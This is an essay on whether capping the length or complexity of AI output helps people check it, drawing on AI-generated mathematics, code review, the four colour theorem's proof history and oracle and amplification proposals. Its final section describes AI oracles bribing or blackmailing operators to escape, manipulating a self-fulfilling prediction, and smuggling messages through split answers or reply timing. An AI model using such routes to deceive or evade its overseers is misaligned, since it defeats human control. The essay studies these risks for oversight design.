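# Limiting the length and complexity of AI output so that people can check it

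## What a limit on output restricts, and what checking requires

A limit on AI output is a rule that an AI system may give only answers, arguments or reasoning below a set length or complexity, so that a person can check them before relying on them. It is one approach to scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. The supervisor, or overseer, might be a mathematician refereeing a proof, a programmer reviewing a change to a program, or a company deciding whether to let an AI agent act.

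An overseer may be less skilled than the system, have too little time to check its output, or both. The shortage of time was easy to see on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems in mathematics. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimated very roughly that this cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers for errors in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs.

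Seventeen known faults in 722 papers may be a good record. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports that a search for counterexamples in 656 preprints from before August 2026 found that about 6% had a central claim that needed reworking. But the count of seventeen may equally be low because people had read so few of the 722 papers by then. *The Industrialization of Noise*, by the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), called the papers' release industrial pollution because the cost of producing an argument had fallen to zero while human attention stayed finite. The paper is a polemic and "zero" is an exaggeration, but the imbalance it describes is real.

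Programmers have the same problem. Lamb (2026), who reviews changes to the open-source query engine Apache DataFusion, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 proposed changes open in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account submitted 12 in under three hours. At Meta, according to *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), the number of significant lines per change rose by 106% in a year, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Having AI review code as well has not obviously helped. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI reviews had no less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and people with the longest queues may be more likely to use AI reviewers.

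### Four things to limit, and the units for each

The size of an output can be measured in several ways, as one problem from the October release shows. The problem is whether an algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. The answer is a yes or a no, which is one bit. The argument for it is a 62-page proof. The model also produced reasoning on the way to the proof, which Leech and colleagues estimate at one to 20 million tokens for an average result (a token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one). The problem came in a batch with 371 others, so the number of submissions is a fourth quantity that someone could limit.

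Limiting one of these does little to limit the others. A one-bit answer can depend on a proof of any length, and a ten-page proof can take a week of reasoning to produce. DataFusion now limits most contributors to three open proposals at a time, but this rule doesn't limit the length of each proposal. It doesn't limit the total number of open proposals either, because more people can start contributing. The number of accounts opening a first proposal each month more than tripled between June and October, and Lamb wrote on 1 December that the queue was still growing.

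A length limit caps the size of an output, measured in bits for a bare answer, tokens for text, lines for a program, pages for a paper or steps for a formal proof. A complexity limit, regardless of the output's length, caps how deeply its parts nest, how many separate cases it distinguishes or how many new concepts the reader has to learn. Neither measure is perfect. The 62-page proof about equations, for example, depends on two other new papers from the same release, so a reader who wants to be sure of it has to read much more than 62 pages.

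### A hard search with an easy check

Limits are attractive because finding an answer and confirming it can take very different amounts of work. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne implied that 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is prime, meaning that no whole number except 1 and itself divides it. On 31 October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented its factors:

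2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

*On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (Cole, 1903) describes the search for the factors of 2^67 − 1. Cole knew that any factor had to have one of a few special forms, so he searched the first sixteen million natural numbers for factors of those forms and found none. He then looked for two squares whose difference is 2^67 − 1, because x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y) gives the factors at once. He used remainders on division by small numbers to rule out nearly every value of x, and after further sifting he found x = 381,015,982,504.

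Popular accounts add that this took him "three years of Sundays" and that he multiplied the factors at the blackboard without speaking. The historian Leo Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, found no source for either detail except the writer E. T. Bell, whom historians tend to distrust. But anyone can check the factorisation itself on paper, without relying on testimony. Multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one takes 108 single-digit products and some addition.

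The French mathematician Édouard Lucas had already worked on the same number, using a method that tests whether a number is prime without finding its factors. Cole reports that Lucas announced that his calculations indicated neither 2^67 − 1 nor 2^89 − 1 was prime. He was right about the first, but 2^89 − 1 is prime. Both claims were short, but a reader could have found out which was true only by redoing the work. Cole's factors are what computer scientists call a certificate, which is data supplied with an answer so that a simple procedure can confirm it.

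A claim that no solution exists has no such obvious evidence. If 2^61 − 1 is prime, it has no pair of smaller factors, so there is no pair to show. The most direct check would try divisors up to about 1.5 billion. Cole called an earlier published proof "hardly satisfactory" and did a new computation to satisfy himself. Mathematicians have since found short certificates for primes, though these rely on theorems rather than plain multiplication. For many other claims that something doesn't exist, nobody knows of any short evidence. The four colour theorem of 1976 is another such claim, that no map needs more than four colours, and its proof relied on a computer to work through the cases.

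### Provers, verifiers and programs that check proofs

Computer scientists call the two roles in such an exchange the prover and the verifier. The prover, which may be a person, a program or a model, supplies an answer and an argument for it. The verifier checks the argument, usually with less ability or less time than the prover. A good arrangement is complete and sound. Completeness means that every correct answer has an argument the verifier will accept. Soundness means that no argument makes the verifier accept a wrong answer. Checking that a number is composite by multiplying its claimed factors has both properties, because every composite number is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1 and no prime is.

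A limit on the length of arguments can make checking incomplete, because some correct answers may have no argument short enough. If the verifier is a fixed procedure, the limit cannot harm soundness, since any argument the verifier accepts with the limit would also pass without it. But if the procedure is already sound, the limit doesn't improve soundness either. People, unlike fixed procedures, tire, skim and accept things that sound right. The hope behind a limit is that they will accept fewer false arguments when each one is short enough to read properly.

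A proof assistant, a program in which a mathematician or an AI model writes out every step of a proof in a formal language, removes most of that reading. OpenAI used one called Lean. A small trusted part of the program, the kernel, checks each step against the rules of logic, and a longer proof takes only more computing time. The kernel confirms the formal statement, which is the exact claim as written in the formal language. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians had in mind. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that no program could take over this judgement even in principle, because it could only compare the statement with another formal statement, whose meaning would raise the same question. If they are right, a person has to judge at some point, but that doesn't mean the judgement has to be long.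 DeMillo and Lipton have a different worry, that the kernel is itself software and may contain bugs.

Chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working towards its answer. It is more like Cole's sixteen million fruitless candidates than the product he announced, since it may contain dead ends and changes of plan that the finished argument leaves out. It may also show overseers what the model is doing when the answer alone would not. Monitorability is how well a reader can predict or detect this. Outsiders often see little of the chain of thought. For the October results, OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. A model can also reason at length and then write a simpler argument for a weaker reader. The accuracy lost by training it to be checkable as well as correct is called the legibility tax.

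### Why short outputs can be slow to check

Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI had released in August 2026. The proofs, which the kernel could check, came to 20.6 megabytes, 379 times the size of the 55.6 kilobytes of formal statements that a person had to read. One of the statements, for a counterexample to a conjecture about operator algebras by the mathematician Alain Connes, was 223 lines long. A person can read that much in an afternoon, but Kallel and El Louadi judged that a specialist who also reads Lean fluently would need days to certify that it expresses what Connes conjectured, because it introduces 22 definitions of its own where it might have used those in the shared library.

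By contrast, a result from October concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The proof that the function has no zeros in a certain region is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the result is nine lines. The statement uses the shared library's definition of the zeta function, which, Leech and colleagues observe, leaves little room for rigging. In these two cases, the number of new definitions, a measure of complexity, is a better guide to the reader's task than the length of the proof.

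In programming, a shorter change is sometimes also easier to check. One change to DataFusion began at more than 1,200 lines. After rework, the version that Lamb and the other maintainers merged had 191 lines and made the new behaviour easy to see. It got shorter because a reviewer kept asking for clarity, not because of a rule about line counts. Another time, several contributors submitted patches that each added special cases for new kinds of query and introduced bugs that gave wrong answers. The maintainers stopped the patches and began work on a general design. Limiting the size of each patch would not have helped, because the problem was the growing number of special cases.

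Shortening AI output can even add to the work of checking it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory of code review from what programmers write about it, argues that AI-written code often arrives without an explanation of its design, so reviewers have to reconstruct the intent before they can check the code. Adding a paragraph that explains the design makes the review quicker, even though the submission is longer. The evidence is opinion rather than measured review times, but anyone who has tried to follow an uncommented program will find the claim plausible.

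### The overseer's time as a budget

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that a human overseer more often lacks the time to check every action than the ability to eventually understand any particular one. The overseer therefore has to decide how much labour to spend on each action, and that amount determines how subtle a fault the review can catch. The essay concedes that some actions could be so subtle that a project's whole budget would not be enough to check them, which makes checking them effectively impossible.

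The experiment by Bowman and colleagues included a task with a deliberately short time limit. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about stories of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without help from a model, four of the five participants answered 49% correctly and the fifth 89%. Time is therefore also a rough measure of how much checking is possible, because some people can check more than others in the same number of minutes.

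Kallel and El Louadi calculate the most outputs that qualified readers can check in a given period by dividing the hours they have available by the hours each output takes. For example, a reviewer who has 40 hours a week and needs two hours per output can check 20 a week. If 50 arrive every week, 30 go unchecked, and after a year the backlog is 1,560. Limiting submissions to 20 a week would stop the backlog from growing, and so would a limit on form that reduced the checking time to 48 minutes per output. Delay is a separate problem from volume, because an agent that needs approval before it acts may stand idle until the reviewer reaches it.

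A limit on length or complexity helps in this arithmetic only if it lowers *a*. A system might stay within the limit by leaving out the rationale, or by packing the difficulty into a few dense definitions, and leave the reader with as much work as before. The limit may also prevent the system from doing some tasks, or make it less accurate, because its output has to fit. The case for limits therefore depends on how much capability is lost and on whether a system can stay within a limit without making its output any easier to check.

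## The case for proofs a person can read in full

A proof is surveyable if a mathematician can read and check all of it. Accepting only surveyable proofs severely limits how long and complex a proof can be. For most of the history of mathematics, nobody had to state this limit, because people wrote proofs for other people to read. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four colour theorem. Mathematicians and philosophers soon began arguing over whether such a proof was good enough. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts revived the argument in October 2026.

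### Five colours in a paragraph

The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Each region has to be in one piece, and regions that touch only at a point do not count as neighbours. In 1852, while colouring a map of the counties of England, Francis Guthrie suspected that four colours were always enough.

Thomas's *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* gives a short proof that five colours are enough for any map. It runs roughly as follows. Suppose that some maps need six colours, and take one with as few regions as possible. Euler's formula implies that one of its regions has at most five neighbours. If that region has four or fewer, the rest of the map can be coloured with five colours, and the region can take a colour that no neighbour has. If it has five, two of them do not border each other, because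 five regions on a flat sheet cannot all border one another. Erasing the borders between the middle region and those two merges the three into one. The new map has fewer regions, so five colours are enough for it. When the borders are redrawn, the two neighbours have the same colour, so the five neighbours use at most four colours and the middle region can take the fifth.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a similar argument for four colours. A region with three neighbours or fewer is again easy. For a region with four, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it, Kempe followed every chain of red and blue regions that starts at the red neighbour. If no chain reaches the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along all of them frees red for the middle region. If a chain does reach it, that chain cuts the green neighbour off from the yellow one, so the same swap works with green and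 yellow. For a region with five neighbours Kempe needed two swaps, and he overlooked that one can spoil the other. Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890, as Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) recounts. Kempe's proof was short and readable, and it had stood for 11 years. Peter Guthrie Tait published another false proof in 1880, and it also lasted 11 years.

### What the computer did in 1976

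Nobody could deal with a region with five neighbours on its own, so later mathematicians looked at clusters of regions. A configuration is a cluster in which each region has a specified number of neighbours. In the simplest case, a configuration is reducible if every four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to the cluster, after swaps like Kempe's where necessary. If some map needed five colours, the smallest such map could not contain a reducible configuration, because the rest of that map would be smaller and so need only four. A set of configurations is unavoidable if any such smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem.

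The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch developed a method called discharging for finding unavoidable sets. Mathematicians need only consider maps in which three regions meet at every corner. Each region, including the outside, starts with a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. By Euler's formula, these charges add up to 12, however large the map is. Charge then moves between nearby regions according to fixed rules. This doesn't change the total, so at least one region must end with a positive charge. All the neighbourhoods in which that can happen together form an unavoidable set. If one of these configurations is not reducible, mathematicians change the rules and try again.

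Appel and Haken worked out the discharging by hand, in roughly 10,000 cases, and used the computer to test whether each configuration was reducible. The regions around a configuration form a ring, and the test must cover every possible colouring of that ring. A ring of 14 regions has 199,291 colourings, counting those that differ only in the names of the colours as one. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes an estimate that testing one configuration with a ring of this size by hand would take about 3,000 hours and be less reliable than using a computer. Appel and Haken's set had nearly 2,000 configurations at first (accounts differ on the exact number) and later 1,482. Even if each took a tenth of the estimated time, one person would need more than 200 working years to test them all, whereas the computers took about 1,200 hours.

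In a 1986 passage quoted by Thomas, Appel and Haken wrote that their proof left the reader with 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. Haken's daughter Dorothea helped to check the microfiche. The best-known error in the proof was in this part, which was made by hand. Ulrich Schmidt had checked about 40% of it by 1981 for a master's thesis in Aachen, and found a significant mistake in the discharging. Appel and Haken corrected that mistake, along with several that others had found, in a 1989 book.

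### Later proofs, and the missing short one

In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a proof of the four color theorem with 633 configurations in a 43-page paper. They used a computer to check the discharging cases as well as the configurations. Their proof is much shorter than Appel and Haken's, but people do less of the checking.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner wrote a proof of the four colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq, so that people had to trust only Coq's kernel and not the earlier programs. Gonthier (2008), in *The Four Colour Theorem*, explains that a person needs to review only the statement of the theorem, and Coq checks the other 99.8% of the text. Kernels can be small enough to read. HOL Light, another proof assistant, has a kernel of fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical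 proof*.

The newest proof, in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026), is longer still. They wanted a faster way to colour large maps, which required many reducible configurations in the same map that do not interfere with one another. Their proof uses more than 8,200 configurations and rules out exceptions among more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods. Their programs sorted these neighbourhoods into groups and checked them within a couple of hours on a 256-core computer.

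| Proof | Configurations | Who or what checked that the set is unavoidable | What checked that each configuration is reducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1976 | nearly 2,000, later 1,482 | People | Computer programs |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633 | A computer program | A computer program |
| Gonthier and Werner, 2005 | 633 | Coq's kernel | Coq's kernel |
| Inoue and colleagues, 2026 | more than 8,200 | Computer programs | Computer programs |

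By December 2026, the four color theorem had no accepted proof that a person could check without a computer. In his 2009 blog post *The Four Color Theorem*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton asked whether one existed. In October 2026, Inoue and colleagues wrote that all correct proofs use computers. One of them, Carsten Thomassen, told Quanta Magazine that he would never stop thinking about a proof that doesn't. In *A Constructive Proof of the Four-Color Theorem*, Ding (2026) had proposed such a proof in February that avoids reducible configurations. Ding's proof would need independent confirmation before anyone relied on it, because the theorem has attracted many false proofs.

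The four colour theorem is a clear example of how requiring proofs that a person can read in full can limit what mathematicians are able to prove. If they had accepted only such proofs, they would have gone 50 years without the theorem and would still know only that five colours are enough. The limit may not be permanent, since nobody has shown that a short proof is impossible.

### Tymoczko's objection and the replies

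In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who called the four-color result a theorem was changing the meaning of "proof". He held that a proof has to convince a rational person, that members of the mathematical community have to be able to check it (he called this being "surveyable"), and that its conclusion has to follow from logical relations between concepts alone. In his view Appel and Haken's argument was not surveyable. It was a traditional proof with a gap, "filled by the results of a well-thought-out experiment". Running a program is an experiment in the sense that the result is evidence only if the machine worked properly.

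He also imagined a supercomputer reporting that the usual axioms of arithmetic contradict each other, with a proof too long and complex for any mathematician to follow. Most mathematicians would probably suspect the computer before they doubted the axioms. But they would also doubt a colleague who announced the same result with a readable 500-page proof, so the example may show only that a very surprising claim needs very strong evidence.

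Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied in 1980 that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. He argued that a proof shouldn't be rejected because professionals find it hard to follow, just as nobody rejects one because students do. Neil Tennant suggested dividing a long proof among many readers. This could work for 400 pages of microfiche, but the computer's part of the 1976 proof covers about a billion cases. At one minute per case, ten thousand people working full time would need about ten months.

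Long proofs by people also rest on trust. *Two articles on formal computer proof* (2005) quotes the mathematician E. B. Davies, who estimated that in 1875 an able mathematician could absorb the proof of any existing theorem within a few weeks. By 1975, he thought, one could say at most that every theorem had a proof that some mathematician fully understood. Davies counted the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, as another crisis for mathematics because its proof was spread among so many people. Someone who uses the classification has to trust colleagues, much as users of the four colour theorem have to trust a computer.

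In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians rely on one another in practice. They argue that a traditional proof still gives a reason for belief that doesn't depend on testimony, because in principle anyone can check it alone. The argument depends heavily on the phrase "in principle". A proof that would take a whole career to read is also checkable in principle, as is a proof with a billion cases if the reader lives long enough.

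Readers can also check more of a computer proof than Tymoczko's description suggests. The mathematician Oscar Lanford demanded that anyone using a computer in a proof show that the program is correct and understand how the machine rounds numbers and how its operating system works. Inoue and colleagues meet part of this demand. Their programs do no rounding, and a reader can check the method from a plain description and then compare that description with the code. The researchers say they used a computer where the code for a case analysis was easier to understand than the same analysis by hand. If so, the program is more surveyable than the analysis by hand, and readers have to trust only that it ran correctly.

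### Proof as a social process

Also in 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against formal verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. Formal verification was then an attempt to make software reliable by proving mathematically that programs do what they should. As DeMillo and Lipton summarise the paper, a proof is a message. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem after others have read the proof, criticised it, taken it apart, generalised it and absorbed it into their own work.

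Unlike Tymoczko, who asked whether people can read a proof, they asked whether people actually do. A short proof can fail their test if it is so dull that nobody reads it.

The four colour theorem complicates their argument. Nobody could read the 1976 proof in full, but mathematicians still checked it through a long social process. They tested the configurations again with different programs on different computers, Schmidt worked through the discharging, and when rumours of a flaw spread, a journal editor asked Appel and Haken to respond. Other people then found a simpler proof and a formal one. No single person had to read everything, but the process did require decades of interest in one famous problem. Few of the problems in OpenAI's release are likely to receive that much attention.

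### The objections to OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems to produce the October manuscripts, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Lean had checked 162 of them, leaving 560 without a formal proof. Notes released with the files warned of possible errors in the results without formal proofs (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026), and mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of one wrong sign. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

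DeMillo and Lipton object even to the 162 papers with formal proofs. Two of their reasons are that the formal statement may not match the original problem and that the kernel may have bugs. They report that during 2026 both Lean and independent checkers accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. This is a serious criticism of a proof assistant, but it isn't an argument for short proofs, because a bug in the kernel can let through a false proof of any length.

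Their remaining objection would apply even if Lean were perfect. A formal proof provides one bit of information, verified or not verified, and they question how useful that is to anyone who cannot read the proof. They argue that proofs are valuable because people reuse their techniques on other problems. They call a manuscript's utility "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't extract a new idea from it.

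This view has a long history. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recalls an earlier dispute in which William Thurston argued that what mathematicians produce is human understanding, and that formal checking is not the main reason mathematics is reliable. Cohn (2026) made a similar case in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, three weeks before the October release. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the later work that a shortcut creates. Cohn writes that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and that they often produce "math slop": cryptic, poorly motivated arguments full of unnecessary complications. These arguments may be correct and contain important new ideas, but somebody has to do the unpleasant job of working through them, and mathematicians give less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it.

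Cohn doesn't think this fault is unique to AI. His example of an impenetrable proof is the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about how addition and multiplication interact. Cohn argues that even if the proof is valid, it has had little impact because the wider community has not been able to understand it.

De Toffoli and Duede, writing after the announcement of the Riemann hypothesis proof in November, count intelligibility as part of a proof's purpose. Mathematicians should be able to grasp and share a proof, and experts should be able to discuss its ideas. They acknowledge that ordinary proofs have gaps, tacit assumptions and small mistakes, but people can find and repair the mistakes because they can understand the proofs.

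### Wrong, or merely unhelpful?

These critics complain that unread proofs may be wrong and that they teach nobody anything. The four colour theorem shows that a proof can have one of these faults without the other. Kempe's proof was wrong, but later proofs all use his colour swaps. Appel and Haken reached a correct result, though the mathematician Ian Stewart found their proof unsatisfying because the answer seemed "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

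The complaint about error gives some support to a length limit. Schmidt checked 40% of the hand-made part of one proof, and he might have checked all of it if the proof had been a tenth as long. But readers can miss errors even in a proof short enough to read, as they did for a decade with Kempe's and Tait's. Formal proof catches errors of logic more reliably and needs no length limit. The case for a limit is therefore strongest where nobody has a formal proof, as with the 560 manuscripts that Lean had not checked, or where nobody could write one, as with most arguments outside mathematics and software.

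Proof assistants don't resolve the complaint about teaching, but the complaint is too sweeping if it covers every proof that people can't read in full. Gonthier had to develop a new theory of maps on a flat surface to check his proof in Coq, and that theory greatly simplified the argument. Inoue and colleagues found structure in parts of maps that earlier proofs had ignored, and they are now applying their methods to other surfaces, such as the torus. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) catalogues new objects, inequalities and proof methods from the OpenAI manuscripts, and points out that a lemma can still hold when the argument around it fails. The catalogue doesn't prove that mathematicians will use its contents, but it is evidence that the manuscripts contain something to learn.

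A length limit is a poor remedy where the complaint about teaching is justified. Cohn objects to missing motivation and needless complication, and a model could meet a page limit by leaving out the explanation, as it could with code. A limit on the number of separate cases or new concepts would come closer to what he wants.

An overseer has good reason to want an explanation as well as a verdict, even when it is a company that wants to check an answer and does not need to learn any mathematics from it. Cohn argues that people who lack understanding often ask the wrong question, so a correct answer alone may not be what they need. The explanation can be separate from the proof, though, and need not cover every step.

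DeMillo and Lipton do not ask for short proofs either. They write that they do not want to outlaw formal proofs, any more than long, boring calculations. They challenge AI developers to choose one important theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions. That would limit how many results a developer puts forward at once, but the proof behind the talk could be as long as necessary.

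## The case for keeping an AI's answers small, and the objection that small answers achieve little

Mathematicians who ask for readable proofs want to learn from the proofs and find any mistakes. Some AI safety researchers have proposed much tighter limits on output because they worry that a system more capable than its overseers could persuade them in writing to make a bad decision, and that reading the text closely might make this more likely. If the system can give only a few possible answers, people can examine each one beforehand. The main objection is that answers this small achieve too little to be useful.

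### Oracles that choose from a list

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. Its answers alone may be enough to do harm. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed how an oracle might get its operators to release it, for example by bribing or blackmailing them, or by pretending to be benevolent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about the oracle's abilities. They model it as a program that picks whichever output earns the most reward, and suppose that escaping earns more than anything else and that at least one possible output would lead to escape. Their "low-bandwidth" oracle can't pick that output, because it has to choose from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. The list can be as short as "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers,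 the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

For example, the list might name the companies on a stock exchange, and the question might be whose shares will do best over the next week. At the end of the week, the operators give the oracle a reward of 1 if it named the best performer, 0 if it named the worst, and something in between otherwise. The method also works for choices that are harder to score. To find the most promising of several research projects, the operators could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

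This gives up a lot, because the oracle can choose between projects that people have thought of but can't propose a new one or explain its choice. The list also keeps out dangerous messages but not wrong answers, such as a false "yes". To learn whether an answer is right, the operators have to wait for events or find the answer some other way, as with Lucas's claims about primes.

A small answer can also change the thing it predicts. In a made-up market from an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicts. If the company would have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after people have read its prediction would do best to predict 10.5, because the profit would then be exactly 10.5. Someone checking a list of numbers would see nothing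 wrong with that prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone reads it.

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, has no limit on length. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees its answer, and an automatic system scores the answer against what happens. Only these hidden answers can earn a reward, so manipulating a reader cannot increase the oracle's reward. The drawback is that it predicts what would happen if nobody read the prediction. In the experiment, its error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones. The operators also need questions whose answers a program can score, whereas the low-bandwidth oracle can be scored by a person's opinion of the outcome.

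### Counting the bits

An answer of *k* bits can take at most 2^*k* forms. Ten bits allow 1,024 answers, and a person who spent a minute on each could vet them all in about 17 hours. Twenty bits allow just over a million, which would take nearly nine years of full-time work. A page of 3,000 characters, using only the 26 letters and a space, carries about 14,000 bits (3,000 × log₂ 27), and the number of possible pages has 4,295 digits. Most of those pages are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to vet. Once answers are much longer than 20 bits, overseers can't vet every possible answer in advance. They have to read what the system actually wrote, which is the risk that vetting in advance was supposed to remove.

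Limiting the size of each answer does not limit the total. A thousand ten-bit answers carry 10,000 bits, so a company that asked a thousand questions a day would receive a page's worth of information every day and a half. The company could vet each of the 1,024 possible answers and still learn nothing about the 1,024^1,000 sequences in which they might arrive.

Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but who have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. This is fine if they can check the first half before they ask for the second. If they can check only the whole answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could do the same over several questions if its reward depended on all their outcomes,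 so Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that it be rewarded only for its next answer.

The count also assumes that the operators receive no information from the AI except the answer. If they could distinguish 1,024 different delays before a reply, the delay could convey ten more bits with each ten-bit answer.

### Overseers who see only small pieces

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has proposed limiting how much each overseer reads, instead of how much the whole system writes. In *Universality and security amplification*, he defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a cooperative agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging a project. Showing the argument to ten copies of the same person doesn't help, because it will persuade all ten. Christiano suggests breaking each question into simpler ones repeatedly, until every piece is too simple to contain an attack.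 Different people or models answer the pieces and pass their answers on, so no one has to consider anything as complex as the original question. This is known as low-bandwidth oversight.

Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely someone choosing questions at random would be to pick it, not by its length. If μ(*Q*) is the probability of choosing question *Q*, its complexity is −log μ(*Q*). A piece of a question is simpler than the whole if it could also have come from many other questions. For instance, "When did this event happen?" could be part of asking whether the event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If every question breaks into 16 pieces, each piece has to lose about five bits of information about the original. Christiano is sure this isn't the right definition but expects researchers can find a better one.

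He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions contain no attack on a careful overseer, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. He doesn't know where between them attacks would start to appear. These numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^8 two-word phrases, and 10^30 falls between the numbers of seven-word and eight-word phrases, so even the larger number allows less than a line of text.

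People could test the lower figure. Ten people each trying a question every 30 seconds would get through about two million a year. Christiano suspects that deliberate searching would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. But if people searched and found no attacks, that would be weak evidence about attacks that only a more capable system would think of.

Splitting work into small pieces also makes the system lose some of its abilities. A person who translates French well may rely on a feel for whole sentences that they can't put into rules. If no translator is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds of splitting, Christiano writes, the system may not know French at all and may only be able to recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries.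 He hopes that enough copies of this overseer could still solve very hard problems together, partly by learning to use outside sources safely, but he leaves the question open.

Pieces that are harmless separately may also be harmful together, like the two halves of the ten-bit message. One overseer might answer "What does the user want?" and another "What would best achieve that?" Both questions are reasonable, but together the answers lead the system to pursue a rough guess at the user's values as effectively as it can, which Christiano counts as a failure.

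In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, objected to the broader plan that includes this scheme. He could not find a single consistent version of the plan in which everything worked, and he thought Christiano's answers to some difficulties made others worse. This could happen with the size of the pieces, since making them smaller leaves less room for an attack but also less of the human skill the system was supposed to draw on.

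### Yudkowsky's objection to checkable answers

Yudkowsky's best-known objection applies to any output that people can check. It appears in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks, will kill everyone. He argues that a developer gains little by building only a weak, safe system, because another developer will soon build a dangerous one. He compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The first developer therefore needs its system to perform a "pivotal act", something big enough to prevent others from building an AGI that destroys the world. His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI.

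People cannot perform such an act today, so an AI that could plan one would have to know something they don't. Yudkowsky argues that people therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do, and concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". He compares the overseer to someone in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. Even with the complete design, that person wouldn't know the physics needed to understand why the air comes out cold, so a length limit wouldn't help.

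This argument is more convincing about plans than about claims. Cole's factors were new to his audience, but anyone could check them. The same is true of some results that no mathematician had been able to find, such as the five-page counterexample to the invariant subspace problem that Anthropic's Claude found in 2026. Those results are right or wrong when they appear, whereas the value of a plan depends on what happens after somebody carries it out. The thirteenth-century reader could have built the air conditioner and felt the air. People usually check things they don't fully understand by testing them, but Yudkowsky replies that the most dangerous plans allow no second try.

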